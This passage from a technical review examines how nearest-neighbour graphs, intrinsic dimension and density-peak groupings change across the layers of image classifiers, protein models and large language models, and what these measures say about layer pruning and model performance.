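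On difficult categories, DINOv2, a successor to DINO, lags behind the other two models until about layer 10 and then overtakes them. Its score for buses rises from 0.059 at layer 9 to 0.729 at layer 12. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover. On easy categories such as road and sky, DINOv2 catches up with DINO only in the last layer. A late jump therefore requires neither a convolutional network nor class labels. It can also be large for one category and absent for another in the same model.

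Acevedo and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair drawn from a single class. In DINOv2, information imbalance between the two sets, each containing one photograph from every pair, fell steadily to about 0.35 around the last layer. This agrees with the other results that classes are clearest near the output, but an average over all pairs could hide sudden changes in a few classes.

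The training method can also affect the layers at which an image's nearest neighbours come to share its class. *Growing to See* (2026) examines vision transformers that gain layers during training. In versions of DINOv3 trained to imitate a fixed teacher network, nearest-neighbour classification accuracy rose with depth in steps roughly four layers wide. In another family of models, growing the network gave much better intermediate layers after 50,000 training steps, but most of this advantage had gone by 500,000. A layer-by-layer curve from a briefly trained model may therefore look quite different from the curve for the same model after full training.

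### How the groups form during training

Doimo trained a ResNet-152 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and tracked the density peaks at its output. After one epoch, about 90% of a photograph's neighbours were in the same broad category, animal or artefact. Label agreement for the 300 classes rose mostly in the first 13 epochs, while the adjusted Rand index rose steadily throughout training to 0.45.

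The number of peaks grew from 57 to 394. Before training, 67% of the photographs were in groups of more than 10,000, and by epoch 13 no group was that large. During training, as with increasing depth, broad categories appear before single classes, and neighbours become sorted before the groups split. These results come from a single training run, so the exact epochs could easily differ in another.

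### Theories of how classes separate

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a pattern that at first seems to rule out a jump. They measured how mixed the classes are at each layer by

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺),

where S_w describes the spread within classes, S_b the spread between class averages, and ⁺ a form of matrix inverse. In well-trained networks, D fell by about the same factor at every layer:

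D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀

For a 20-layer network trained on Fashion MNIST, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers. He and Su found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and in several convolutional networks, including ResNets measured block by block. The pattern holds for the training data. In the 20-layer network, it did not start to emerge until epoch 100 of 600, because early layers learn to separate the classes sooner than later ones.

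Label agreement in the neighbour graph can stay near chance for some layers and then rise quickly, even if every layer shrinks D by the same factor. Suppose the squared distances within and between classes follow two bell curves of equal width. With 300 classes of 300 photographs and k = 30, label agreement is about 0.08 if the centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart, 0.54 at two and 0.97 at three. If this gap grows as D shrinks, the rise from 0.08 to 0.97 takes between five and six layers at ρ = 0.818.

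This may also explain an apparently conflicting result. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that almost all the reduction in within-class variance happens in the shallower layers, while the angles between class averages keep growing with depth. When a quantity falls by a constant factor per layer, most of the absolute drop comes early. At ρ = 0.818, the first seven layers would produce about three-quarters of the total fall in D, but the neighbours could still change class much later.

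*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) offers a theoretical explanation for progressive separation in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation functions such as ReLU. In small ReLU networks, Hehl and colleagues found that the neighbour graphs divide more clearly into the two classes from layer to layer. However, their curves are averages over 50 networks, which would smooth out jumps that occur at different layers in different networks.

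Some layers can separate the classes more than others. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) trained networks on MNIST with different amounts of nonlinearity and noise. The noise came from sources such as random labels, dropout (switching off random neurons) or a high learning rate. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, most of the separation happened in the last layers. More noise made the layers' contributions more equal, and a great deal of noise shifted most of the separation to the early layers. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed equally.

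They explain this with a chain of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end. The stretch of each spring represents how much one layer separates the classes, and friction represents nonlinearity. A block stops when the difference in pull between the springs on either side no longer exceeds the friction. Each spring therefore stretches further than the one before it by

μ / κ,

where μ is the friction and κ the stiffness of the springs. Shaking the chain helps the blocks overcome friction and evens out the springs. If friction is stronger in the backward direction, enough shaking makes the early springs stretch the most.

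The theory assumes that all hidden layers are alike, but the stages of ResNet-152 differ in width and resolution. The theory still suggests an experiment. If low noise in training contributes to the late jump, training ResNet-152 with more dropout or a higher learning rate should make label agreement rise earlier and more gradually.

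## What the graphs show in transformers

In most of the image classifiers above, label agreement is highest at the output. But in 2023 Valeriani and colleagues found that in transformers trained on unlabelled proteins or images, proteins with a common ancestor and photographs of the same class are closest to each other in the middle of the network. Later studies of language models also found distinct groups of layers, but their results differ on which layers arrange texts by meaning.

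### Proteins and pixels

ESM-2 is a family of models that read a protein as a sequence of amino acids and are trained to fill in hidden ones. Valeriani and colleagues compared the neighbour lists of adjacent blocks for 25,299 proteins, using versions with 12, 33 and 36 blocks.

About half of a protein's neighbours change at every block over the first 40% of the network. In the two larger models, more than 90% then stay the same from one block to the next, until the neighbours change quickly again near the output. The neighbours never become as stable in the smallest model, perhaps because the same processing is spread over only 12 blocks.

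Image GPT shows a milder version of this pattern. Adjacent blocks share about 70% of their neighbours in the first 40% of the network and about 90% after that, with another large change in the last blocks. In ResNet-152, by contrast, the neighbours change slowly through most of the network, and the largest later changes occur near the output.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

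The estimated intrinsic dimension is highest in the blocks where neighbours change fastest. Valeriani and colleagues estimated it using only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are a sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

Suppose the samples are spread evenly around sample i in d dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. A ball with a radius x times smaller has x⁻ᵈ of the volume, so

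P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ.

The value of d that best fits the observed ratios, with a small correction for bias, is

d = (N − 1) / Σᵢ log μᵢ.

A sample's second-nearest neighbour is typically 12% farther away than its nearest in six dimensions, but only 2% farther in 32. A high dimension estimate therefore means that a sample's nearest neighbours are almost equally close to it.

The estimate needs many samples. In the six-sample example, it is 1.6 at layer 1 and 0.96 at layer 2, although the samples lie on a line at both layers. With N samples, the random error is roughly 1/√N of the estimate, or about 40% for six samples and 1% for 10,000.

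Even in large datasets, slight noise in every coordinate makes a flat sheet look thick at the smallest distances, which raises the estimated dimension. Valeriani and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on random subsets, where neighbours are farther apart, and reported the result for a quarter of the data, where the estimate was fairly stable. Gride, an estimator that Doimo describes in his thesis, avoids discarding samples by using more distant neighbours, such as the 16th and 32nd.

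| | ESM-2 | Image GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dimension in the first peak, smallest to largest model | 20, 25, 32 | 25, 28, 32 |
| Dimension after the first peak | 5–7 | About 22 |
| Later layers | Long plateau, then a rise | Second, lower peak in the two larger models |
| Highest label agreement | About 0.8 | 0.15, 0.27, 0.35 |
| Where it is highest | On the plateau | About 40% of the way through |

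Near-ties in distance may partly explain why neighbours change more when the dimension is high. The same relative error in distance replaces about five times as many neighbours at a dimension of 32 as at 6, provided only a small share of neighbours is replaced. But label agreement in ESM-2 rises steadily during the first peak, so the new neighbours are not just random replacements.

The peak also appears first during training. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, it was present after 10,000 training steps, while the later layers still resembled those of an untrained model. The later layers' dimension fell substantially between steps 10,000 and 30,000.

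### Why the middle layers match the labels best

For proteins, the label was the superfamily. Valeriani and colleagues left out neighbours from the same family, a smaller group of closer relatives, so the test measured whether the model placed distant relatives near each other. Label agreement was about 0.8 on the plateau and 0.4 at the last hidden layer.

Researchers have compared transformers such as ESM-2 to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. To fill in a missing amino acid, ESM-2 can use the rest of the sequence to identify the kind of protein. At that stage, distantly related proteins have similar representations. But the model has to predict a specific amino acid at a specific position, where distant relatives often differ, so its last blocks have to restore the details that distinguish them. A classifier has no such stage because it outputs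 only the class.

Averaging over tokens may exaggerate the decline. Near the output, each token's vector mostly has to identify one amino acid, so a protein's average vector may largely reflect how often each amino acid occurs. Unrelated proteins with similar compositions could then become neighbours, even if their individual tokens still contained information about ancestry. Valeriani and colleagues didn't compare averaging with other ways to represent a whole protein.

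The result is still useful for finding related proteins. In ProtT5, another protein model, searching a plateau layer for a protein's nearest relative was about 6% more accurate than searching the last layer, and it required no extra training.

Image GPT's highest label agreement, 0.35, is about 100 times the chance level but far below the 0.83 at the output of ResNet-152. Doimo found no density peaks for single classes in Image GPT's middle layers, although images there tend to have neighbours of their own class. Label agreement rose with model size, but some of the improvement may come from resolution, because the largest model received images of 64 × 64 pixels and the smallest received images of 32 × 32.

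In a preliminary test on text with Llama 2 70B, the dimension peaked three times across the layers. Sentences with the same sentiment were closest together at the low point between the first two peaks, about 30% of the way through the network.

### Exam questions in Llama and Mistral

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues looked for groups in text with the density-peak method that had revealed the classes in ResNet-152. They used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four possible answers to each question, A to D. They represented each question by the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer.

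They compared two ways of improving the answers. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the weights on further questions. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the groups matched the subjects and the answers.

| Model | Subjects, no examples | Subjects, five examples | Answers, five examples | Answers, fine-tuned |
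|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | About 0.25 | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | About 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | Below 0.18 | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | 0.20 |

The groups match subjects best in the early layers. At layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, with five examples in the prompt, 75 of the 77 groups had more than 80% of their questions from one subject. Related subjects were also close together in the tree, with medicine and biology on one branch and mathematics, physics and chemistry on another. ResNet-152 forms a similar hierarchy only in its last few layers.

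Repeated text could be a simpler explanation for part of this grouping. The examples came from a pool with only five questions per subject, so all five-example prompts on astronomy contain the same five astronomy questions. Prompts with that much text in common could become neighbours even if the model didn't represent astronomy as a subject. However, shared examples can't explain why physics is near chemistry, and the groups matched the subjects to some extent without any examples. Giving each question its own examples would show how much of the 0.82 depends on repeated text.

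Around layer 16, halfway through Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension peaks and the number of groups in the five-example case falls from 60–70 to 10–20. In the fine-tuned models, four or five large groups then form, most of them dominated by one answer letter.

The scores for answers look low because the models often choose the wrong letter. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B is right 65% of the time, so groups that matched its choices perfectly would score only about 0.28 against the correct answers, assuming that the four letters are equally common and the errors are evenly spread. The actual score is close, at 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.51 for Llama 3 70B and 0.24 for Mistral.

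With few-shot prompting, the two smaller models reached similar accuracy, but the questions did not form clear groups by answer. A model can choose correctly as long as each question falls on the right side of a boundary, even if many questions lie near it. In Llama 3 70B, which was more accurate, the groups also formed with few-shot prompting.

Doimo and colleagues then measured how much each layer's nearest neighbours overlapped before and after fine-tuning. The overlap fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral, and from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33 in Llama 3 70B. So fine-tuning changes the late layers most, but it also replaces about half of the neighbours in the early layers of the smaller models.

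Some decline with depth would occur even if fine-tuning changed all the weights equally, because each layer also receives the changes from earlier layers. But this would more likely produce a gradual decline than a drop within four layers. The drop also occurs where groups by answer begin to form, which makes a real change in the middle of the network more likely.

### Retention in 31 text models

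Jiang and colleagues took texts from 30 tasks, such as search and classification, and measured how many neighbours each text keeps between adjacent layers in 31 models. They averaged the Jaccard similarity over the last third of the layers and subtracted the average over the first third.

| Family | Models | Late minus early retention |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedders | 13 | +0.015 |
| Decoder embedders | 12 | +0.144 |
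| Base language models | 6 | +0.121 |

Embedders turn a text into a vector for search or comparison. Encoder embedders let every token use the whole text, while decoder embedders are built from language models in which each token can use only earlier ones. Retention is therefore nearly the same at the input and output ends of the encoders, whereas neighbours in the other two families become more stable towards the output.

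The difference between the first and last thirds doesn't measure what happens in the middle. An encoder with a retention of 0.7 at both ends and 0.4 in between would score zero. That pattern would fit the explanation Jiang and colleagues propose, that encoders do much of their processing in the middle layers.

Being an encoder doesn't guarantee a flat curve, since ESM-2 is also an encoder and keeps far more neighbours after the first 40% of its blocks than within them. The embedders were further trained to pull matching texts together, which could affect how many neighbours they keep near the output. Differences in pooling could also explain part of the gap between families.

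The task affected the results less than the model family did. Jiang and colleagues compared each layer's groups with those of the final layer, and in all three families the scores were 4–8% higher for search tasks than for classification. They attribute this to search models arranging texts by relative distance from early on.

### Graphs of the tokens in one prompt

All these graphs have one point per text, protein or image. In *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) instead built a separate graph for each prompt, with its 1,024 tokens as the points. They used 2,244 prompts with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

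They then shuffled the tokens to test how much the graphs depend on meaningful text. They cut each prompt into 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 equal blocks and put the blocks in random order. Cutting a prompt into four blocks leaves long passages intact, while cutting it into 1,024 shuffles every token separately. Every version of a prompt contains the same tokens, so any difference between the graphs must come from the order of the tokens.

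Shuffling raised the intrinsic dimension, most clearly at its peak in the early to middle layers. Around that peak, adjacent layers of Llama 3 8B also shared fewer neighbours when the text was shuffled. In other layers, the overlap was about the same with or without shuffling. The comparison used k = 2, and values from 1 to 6 gave similar results.

Near-ties alone could explain the lower overlap in shuffled prompts, where a token's first two neighbours are more nearly equidistant. The lower overlap is therefore not enough to show that the model keeps related words together only in coherent text. The overlap result appears in the first version of the paper but not in the current one.

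The current version adds a test in which the researchers replaced random words and kept the rest in order. Replacing 10% of the words already raised the dimension, and the increase levelled off at about 50%. The measure is therefore sensitive to local nonsense as well as complete disorder.

### How the choice of token changes the result

The same measurement can give opposite results for the tokens of one prompt and the last tokens of many prompts.

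Shuffling prompts raises the intrinsic dimension of the tokens within each prompt, but lowers that of the last tokens across prompts. Cheng and colleagues likewise found a much smaller peak in intrinsic dimension for random text than for normal text, and no peak in untrained models. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the last tokens of shuffled texts vary in fewer ways because they have less meaning in common. Within a single prompt, shuffling makes the next token harder to predict, which is associated with a higher dimension.

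The relation between dimension and prediction error also depends on this choice. For OPT-6.7B, a language model from 2022, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69 across prompts when the points were the tokens of each prompt. Earlier work with last tokens found a correlation across datasets of 0.13, indistinguishable from zero, with the same estimator and 0.51 with a different one.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out a similar difference in cosine similarity in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. In Llama, tokens from the same prompt become more similar with depth. The average similarity between last tokens from different prompts changes little across layers, staying at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia. Tokens in one prompt influence each other, so their convergence is not surprising.

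The studies also disagree about where a model arranges its inputs by meaning.

| Study | One point per | Test | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Protein or image, averaged over tokens | Superfamily or image class | After the first dimension peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | Text, from its last token | Probes for grammar and meaning | From the peak onwards |
| Doimo and colleagues | Question, from its last token | Exam subject, with five examples | Well before the peak |

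Pooling can't be the whole reason, because the last two studies both use the last token. An exam subject is probably easier to identify than grammatical structure, especially when the prompt contains five questions on it. An example's nearest neighbours can share its subject many layers before a probe can recover the finer content of the sentence. Describing a layer by the property that neighbours share there is therefore safer than calling it the layer where meaning appears.

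### Can the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rising curves cannot show the true intrinsic dimension. Their proof starts from a standard definition. If μ(B(x, r)) is the share of the data within distance r of a point x, the dimension at x is

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r approaches 0.

Most network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch any distance by at most a fixed factor L. All data within r of a point x therefore end up within Lr of x's new position, so the ball of radius Lr there contains at least as large a share of the data as the original ball of radius r. As r approaches zero, the factor L no longer matters, so the dimension at x can fall but cannot rise.

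Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of almost every network measured. A constant bias can't explain this, because it would leave the direction of the curve unchanged. The mismatch is even greater for language models, because a limited vocabulary allows only a finite number of texts up to a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero at every layer.

The proof allows another interpretation of the estimates. A long thread wound into a ball is one-dimensional under a microscope but three-dimensional at the scale of the ball, and a layer can fold a surface in much the same way. An estimate based on samples some distance apart can then rise even though the dimension in the mathematical limit stays the same, because the estimate describes how the data are arranged at that distance.

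The proof also does not directly cover graphs that use only the last token, because the theorem applies to the whole set of tokens and the last token's vector at each layer depends on all the tokens at the layer before. For example, texts that end in a full stop start with nearly identical last-token vectors, which move apart as attention brings in information from the rest of each text. If the inputs could vary continuously, the true dimension of these last-token vectors could rise without contradicting the theorem. The argument about finite sets would still apply to real text.

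Schulte and Rügamer measured the distances from 10,000 prompts to their neighbours in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They found a consistent pattern in which the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. If two neighbours at distances of 1.0 and 1.2 each move one unit farther away, the ratio of their distances falls from 1.2 to 1.1, and the estimated dimension goes up.

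The curves also closely resembled those for entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over different directions:

H = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. Entropy rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, as the dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that both reflect how the variance is distributed, though they haven't proved that one determines the other. They recommend reporting entropy alongside the dimension.

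The criticism doesn't affect neighbourhood overlap or label agreement, which don't use the intrinsic dimension. Density peaks depend on it partly. A higher d doesn't change how the samples rank by density, but it magnifies the differences between them, so more peaks survive the merging step. In the MMLU study, Doimo and colleagues varied the strictness of that step, which has a similar effect to varying d, and the groups in the five-example case remained fairly stable.

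### State-space models and models that process images

Similar neighbours also form in language models that aren't transformers. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares transformers with state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of using attention to look back at every token. Using 10,000 tokens and k = 10, it reports high overlap between the nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model at matching depths, although the overall shapes of their representations differ. In Pythia, this similarity was in place by training step 5,000 of 143,000. Some of the overlap may arise simply because repeated occurrences of a common word are likely to be neighbours in any trained model.

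In models that process both images and text, one can also check whether an image has the same neighbours as its caption. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) does this for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model with an image encoder attached, before and after training on visual tasks. The table gives the information imbalance between image layers and late text layers, averaged over both directions. Lower values mean more similar neighbours.

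| Image layers | Before training on visual tasks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Middle | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Late | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Before this training, the late image layers already matched the text well, and the training mainly improved the match in earlier layers. The comparison averaged over caption tokens and over the last 30% of image tokens, so the result might not hold for other parts of the image.

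*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that image tokens settle early in six models while text tokens keep changing, based on entropy, intrinsic dimension and curvature. The results above complicate that claim, because late image layers in LLaVA match the text much better than middle ones do, even after training. An image's neighbours may keep changing after these overall measures level off, or the models may differ.

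*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that models differ. In Cambrian, which attaches a separate image encoder to a language model, the dimension of the image representations stays low until around the transition from the middle to the deep layers, then rises. In EVE, which learns to process images and text within one network, it starts to rise earlier. Measuring neighbour overlap between adjacent layers for image tokens alone, in both kinds of model, would show more directly when the tokens' neighbours stop changing.

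## How far the graphs explain what a model does

In ResNet-152, many photographs get new neighbours soon after layer 142, and the new neighbours mostly share the photograph's class. One could make three different claims about this:

- The arrangement of the photographs changes after layer 142.
- The layers after 142 compute the class.
- The network's answer depends on the new arrangement.

The graphs directly support only the claim about how the activations are arranged. Linear probes could already recover much of the class information earlier in the network, so the last layers may mainly make that information affect the distances between activations more. An ordinary classifier never looks up a photograph's neighbours, unlike deep k-nearest neighbours, which bases its prediction on them. Testing whether the classifier's output depends on the arrangement requires changing the activations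 and checking whether the output changes.

### Different neighbours, same function

A layer with two ReLU units might give three samples the activation vectors A = (1, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (3, 1). Multiplying the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activations ten times larger, since ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the increase exactly.

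| | Original | Second unit multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors of A, B and C | (1, 1), (1, 2), (3, 1) | (1, 10), (1, 20), (3, 10) |
| Distance from A to B | 1 | 10 |
| Distance from A to C | 2 | 2 |
| Outgoing weights | 2 and 3 | 2 and 0.3 |
| Weighted sums for A, B and C | 5, 8, 9 | 5, 8, 9 |

A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C, but the next layer receives the same sums, so no output changes. Cosine distance has the same problem. Multiplying the first unit by 10 instead leaves B as A's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance but makes C the nearest by cosine distance.

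Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe other changes that do not affect the output. If a neuron is added with outgoing weights of zero, its activations count towards every distance, although no later layer uses them. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies makes it count twice in the squared distances.

To show how much freedom a network has in its hidden activations, researchers trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, plotted as a table, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image, though its exact outputs could differ. Even when the researchers allowed only changes that preserved every output exactly, they could make the similarities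 between the images' hidden activations stop reflecting the task.

Rescaling works for hidden units inside a layer. It is harder to apply to the vector that a transformer carries from block to block, because normalisation divides this vector by a length that depends on all its coordinates.

### Signals too weak to affect the neighbours

The neighbours also may not reflect information that the network uses, as in the earlier example of a probe that separated cats from dogs using a single coordinate, which was either +1 or −1. If the 100 unrelated coordinates each have a standard deviation of 3, each adds 2 × 3² = 18 to the average squared distance between two samples, for a total of 1,800. A difference in class adds only 2² = 4.

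The squared distance varies by about 250 from pair to pair, so the class hardly affects which samples are closest. With 10,000 samples in two equal classes and k = 10, about 52% of a sample's neighbours would share its class, compared with 50% by chance.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a milder version of this in a trained network. The network had to report two features of a list of binary values, an easy one that was a linear function of the list and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. It learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

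Neighbours at this layer should therefore match on the easy feature much more often than on the hard one. Someone who saw only the graph might conclude that the network had barely learned the hard feature.

The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), suggest two causes for the gap in variance between easy and hard features. One is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several different ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

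This also affects comparisons between models. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In another test, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks. Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and similar numbers need not have similar encrypted forms.

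### What training does to the distances

These examples show what is possible, but training doesn't choose the scales arbitrarily. Braun and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks, small random errors in the weights raise the expected loss by an amount proportional to

‖H‖² + ‖W‖²,

if the errors in the two layers are suitably scaled. Here ‖H‖² is the sum of all squared hidden activations and ‖W‖² the sum of all squared outgoing weights. If one multiplies a unit's activations by s and divides its outgoing weights by s, its part of the sum becomes s²h² + w²/s², where h and w are the original lengths of its activations and outgoing weights. This is smallest when s² = w/h, so an arbitrary scale makes the network less robust.

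All networks that minimise the sum have the same table of dot products between the samples' hidden activation vectors. Distances follow from dot products, since ‖x − y‖² = x·x + y·y − 2(x·y), so these networks also have the same Euclidean neighbour graph. In this setting, the training data alone determine the graph. Neither low error on new data nor robustness to input noise determines it.

They found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on MNIST. When they added noise to the weights, networks with rescaled, useless or duplicated neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because some of the noise averaged out. Their theory doesn't cover which solution training reaches, but they cite other research suggesting that gradient descent tends to favour solutions with such advantages.

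*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives a more general result for the inner layers of many models, including classifiers and language models. It shows that if the later layers neither stretch nor shrink small distances too much, the representation is nearly fixed, up to rotations and other rigid movements, which preserve Euclidean neighbours. This condition limits cases like the rescaled unit above, because the next layer has to shrink one direction tenfold. The paper acknowledges that the condition is difficult to test in practice. Near-ties can also still swap places, because the representation is only nearly fixed.

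Other results give less reason to think that models with similar outputs have similar neighbour graphs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost the same output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, and still have dissimilar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) looks for measures of output difference that do guarantee similarity. But it treats two representations as equivalent if an invertible linear map turns one into the other, and such a map can change which points are nearest neighbours.

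One can also weight each coordinate by how strongly the next layer uses it. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) ranks neurons for pruning by multiplying the variance of each neuron's activations by the squared length of its outgoing weights. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change this product. The same idea gives a weighted distance:

d²(x, y) = Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² (xⱼ − yⱼ)²

Here wⱼ is the list of neuron j's outgoing weights. In the example with A, B and C, the weighted distances are the same before and after rescaling, and neurons with no outgoing weights no longer count. Duplicating a neuron still changes the distances, because two copies with halved weights together contribute only half as much as the original.

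Using the whole weight matrix, with d(x, y) = ‖W(x − y)‖, solves the problem with duplicates. But this is the distance between the inputs to the next layer's activation function, and one can rescale that layer's units too. The weighted graph is therefore most useful as a check. If a change in the neighbours disappears after weighting, it probably reflects the scale of some units more than anything the next layer uses.

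### Predicting which model performs better

Even if neighbours don't explain a model's answers, they might help predict how well the model performs. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 25 text-embedding models on 30 tasks. They measured how many of each data point's 20 nearest neighbours stayed the same between adjacent layers in the last third of the network, then correlated this late retention with the models' official benchmark scores.

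They also used their measure of groups in the neighbour graph, described earlier. If C_l(τ) is the grouping at layer l when only the shortest τ per cent of the edges in the 30-nearest-neighbour graph remain, and L is the final layer, this graph-partition measure is

G(l) = ∫ I(C_l(τ); C_L(τ)) dτ, for τ from 5 to 95

I is the mutual information between two groupings C and C′,

I(C; C′) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

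where p(a) is the share of samples in group a of C, p(b) the share in group b of C′, and p(a, b) the share in both. If six samples form the groups ABC and DEF at both layers, I is log 2, or 0.69. If they form a single group at either layer, I is 0. But if one layer separates all six samples and the other has ABC and DEF, I is again 0.69. The measure therefore doesn't penalise a layer for splitting samples too finely, although using the same percentile at both layers limits the problem.

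To get one value per model, they took the highest mutual information at each layer and averaged these values across layers. They compared both graph measures with a measure of how far the main directions of variation turn between the first and last layers.

| Measure | Mean rank correlation, 25 embedding models | Significant tasks out of 30 | Correlation with MMLU, 6 base language models |
|---|---|---|---|
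| Turn of the main directions | 0.64 | 28 | 0.64 |
| Late neighbour retention | 0.58 | 26 | 0.46 |
| Graph-partition measure | 0.52 | 23 | 0.64 |

The correlation for late retention ranged from 0.17 for finding duplicate questions to 0.80 for searching financial questions and answers. It is high enough to help choose among models when there are no labels, but it doesn't show that stable neighbours make a model better.

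Late retention also differs between model families. Eight of the 12 decoder embedders are built on Mistral 7B, while the encoder embedders are mostly based on the much smaller BERT. Late retention could therefore partly be a proxy for a model's size or family, and calculating the correlation separately within each family would help rule this out. Among the base language models, GPT-2 XL kept almost as many neighbours as Mistral 7B, with average Jaccard similarities of 0.78 and 0.81. But GPT-2 XL scored 26 on the MMLU exam, close to the 25 expected from guessing, while Mistral scored 64.

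### Removing layers

A model might still work without a layer that hardly changes the neighbours. Jiang and colleagues tested this by removing layers from five models, without retraining, and measuring the change in score on three tasks. They always kept the first three and last three layers, and removed 5–20% of the rest. The neighbour rule removed the layers with the highest retention first, and the graph-partition rule removed those whose groups best matched the final layer's.

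| Layers removed | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −4.8% | −4.1% | −5.9% | −12.1% |
| From the end | −6.7% | −11.8% | −14.8% | −13.1% |
| By neighbour retention | −9.5% | −14.9% | −15.1% | −15.5% |
| By graph partition | −5.1% | −7.0% | −2.4% | −6.1% |

On average, the neighbour rule did worse than random removal at every budget, partly because of a few very bad results. In E5-large, an encoder embedder, removing 10% of the layers by neighbour retention cut the score for financial search by 73%. The neighbour rule was level with random removal at 5% and worse at the larger budgets when compared by the median over the 15 combinations of model and task.

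The neighbour rule also tends to remove late layers, where neighbours are often the most stable. For Nemotron, one of the decoder embedders, the rule gave exactly the same scores as removing layers from the end, so it almost certainly removed the same ones. Those layers may make small changes that the output depends on. In the example with the class coordinate, a layer could write the class into the activations while replacing hardly any neighbours.

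The graph-partition rule beat random removal on average at removal budgets of 15% and 20%, and had the best median at every budget. At 15%, it did better than random removal in 10 of the 15 combinations, but two gains of more than 40% raised its average considerably. Without those two combinations, the average loss is 9.1% for the graph-partition rule and 5.4% for random removal. Excluding only the rule's two best results is harsh, but it shows that a few results can strongly affect a mean over 15 combinations.

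Gardinazzi and colleagues removed the layers on the plateau they had found with zigzag persistence. For comparison, they removed the same number of layers using two published rules based on the similarity of activations. Both published rules picked the same layers.

| Model | Removed by persistence | Removed by similarity | MMLU, full model | MMLU, persistence | MMLU, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
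| Llama 2 7B | 20–27 | 21–28 | 45.7 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20–28 | 20–28 | 65.1 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20–29 | 19–28 | 62.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |

The large difference for Mistral comes from one layer. Both methods removed layers 20–28, but persistence also removed layer 29, while the similarity rules removed layer 19 and lost 15 more points. In Llama 2, a similar one-layer shift made persistence the worse choice. Persistence therefore finds roughly the right region, but shifting the region by one layer can change the score a lot, and neither method reliably finds the best boundaries. The losses can also be large. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a text, Mistral fell from 62.8 to 36.7, where guessing gives 25.

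In another experiment, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed blocks of five adjacent layers, starting two layers later each time. Without the early layers, the models scored little better than chance on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Removing layers after the middle did little harm, except near the output, where performance dropped again. These results fit the phases they had found with the graphs.

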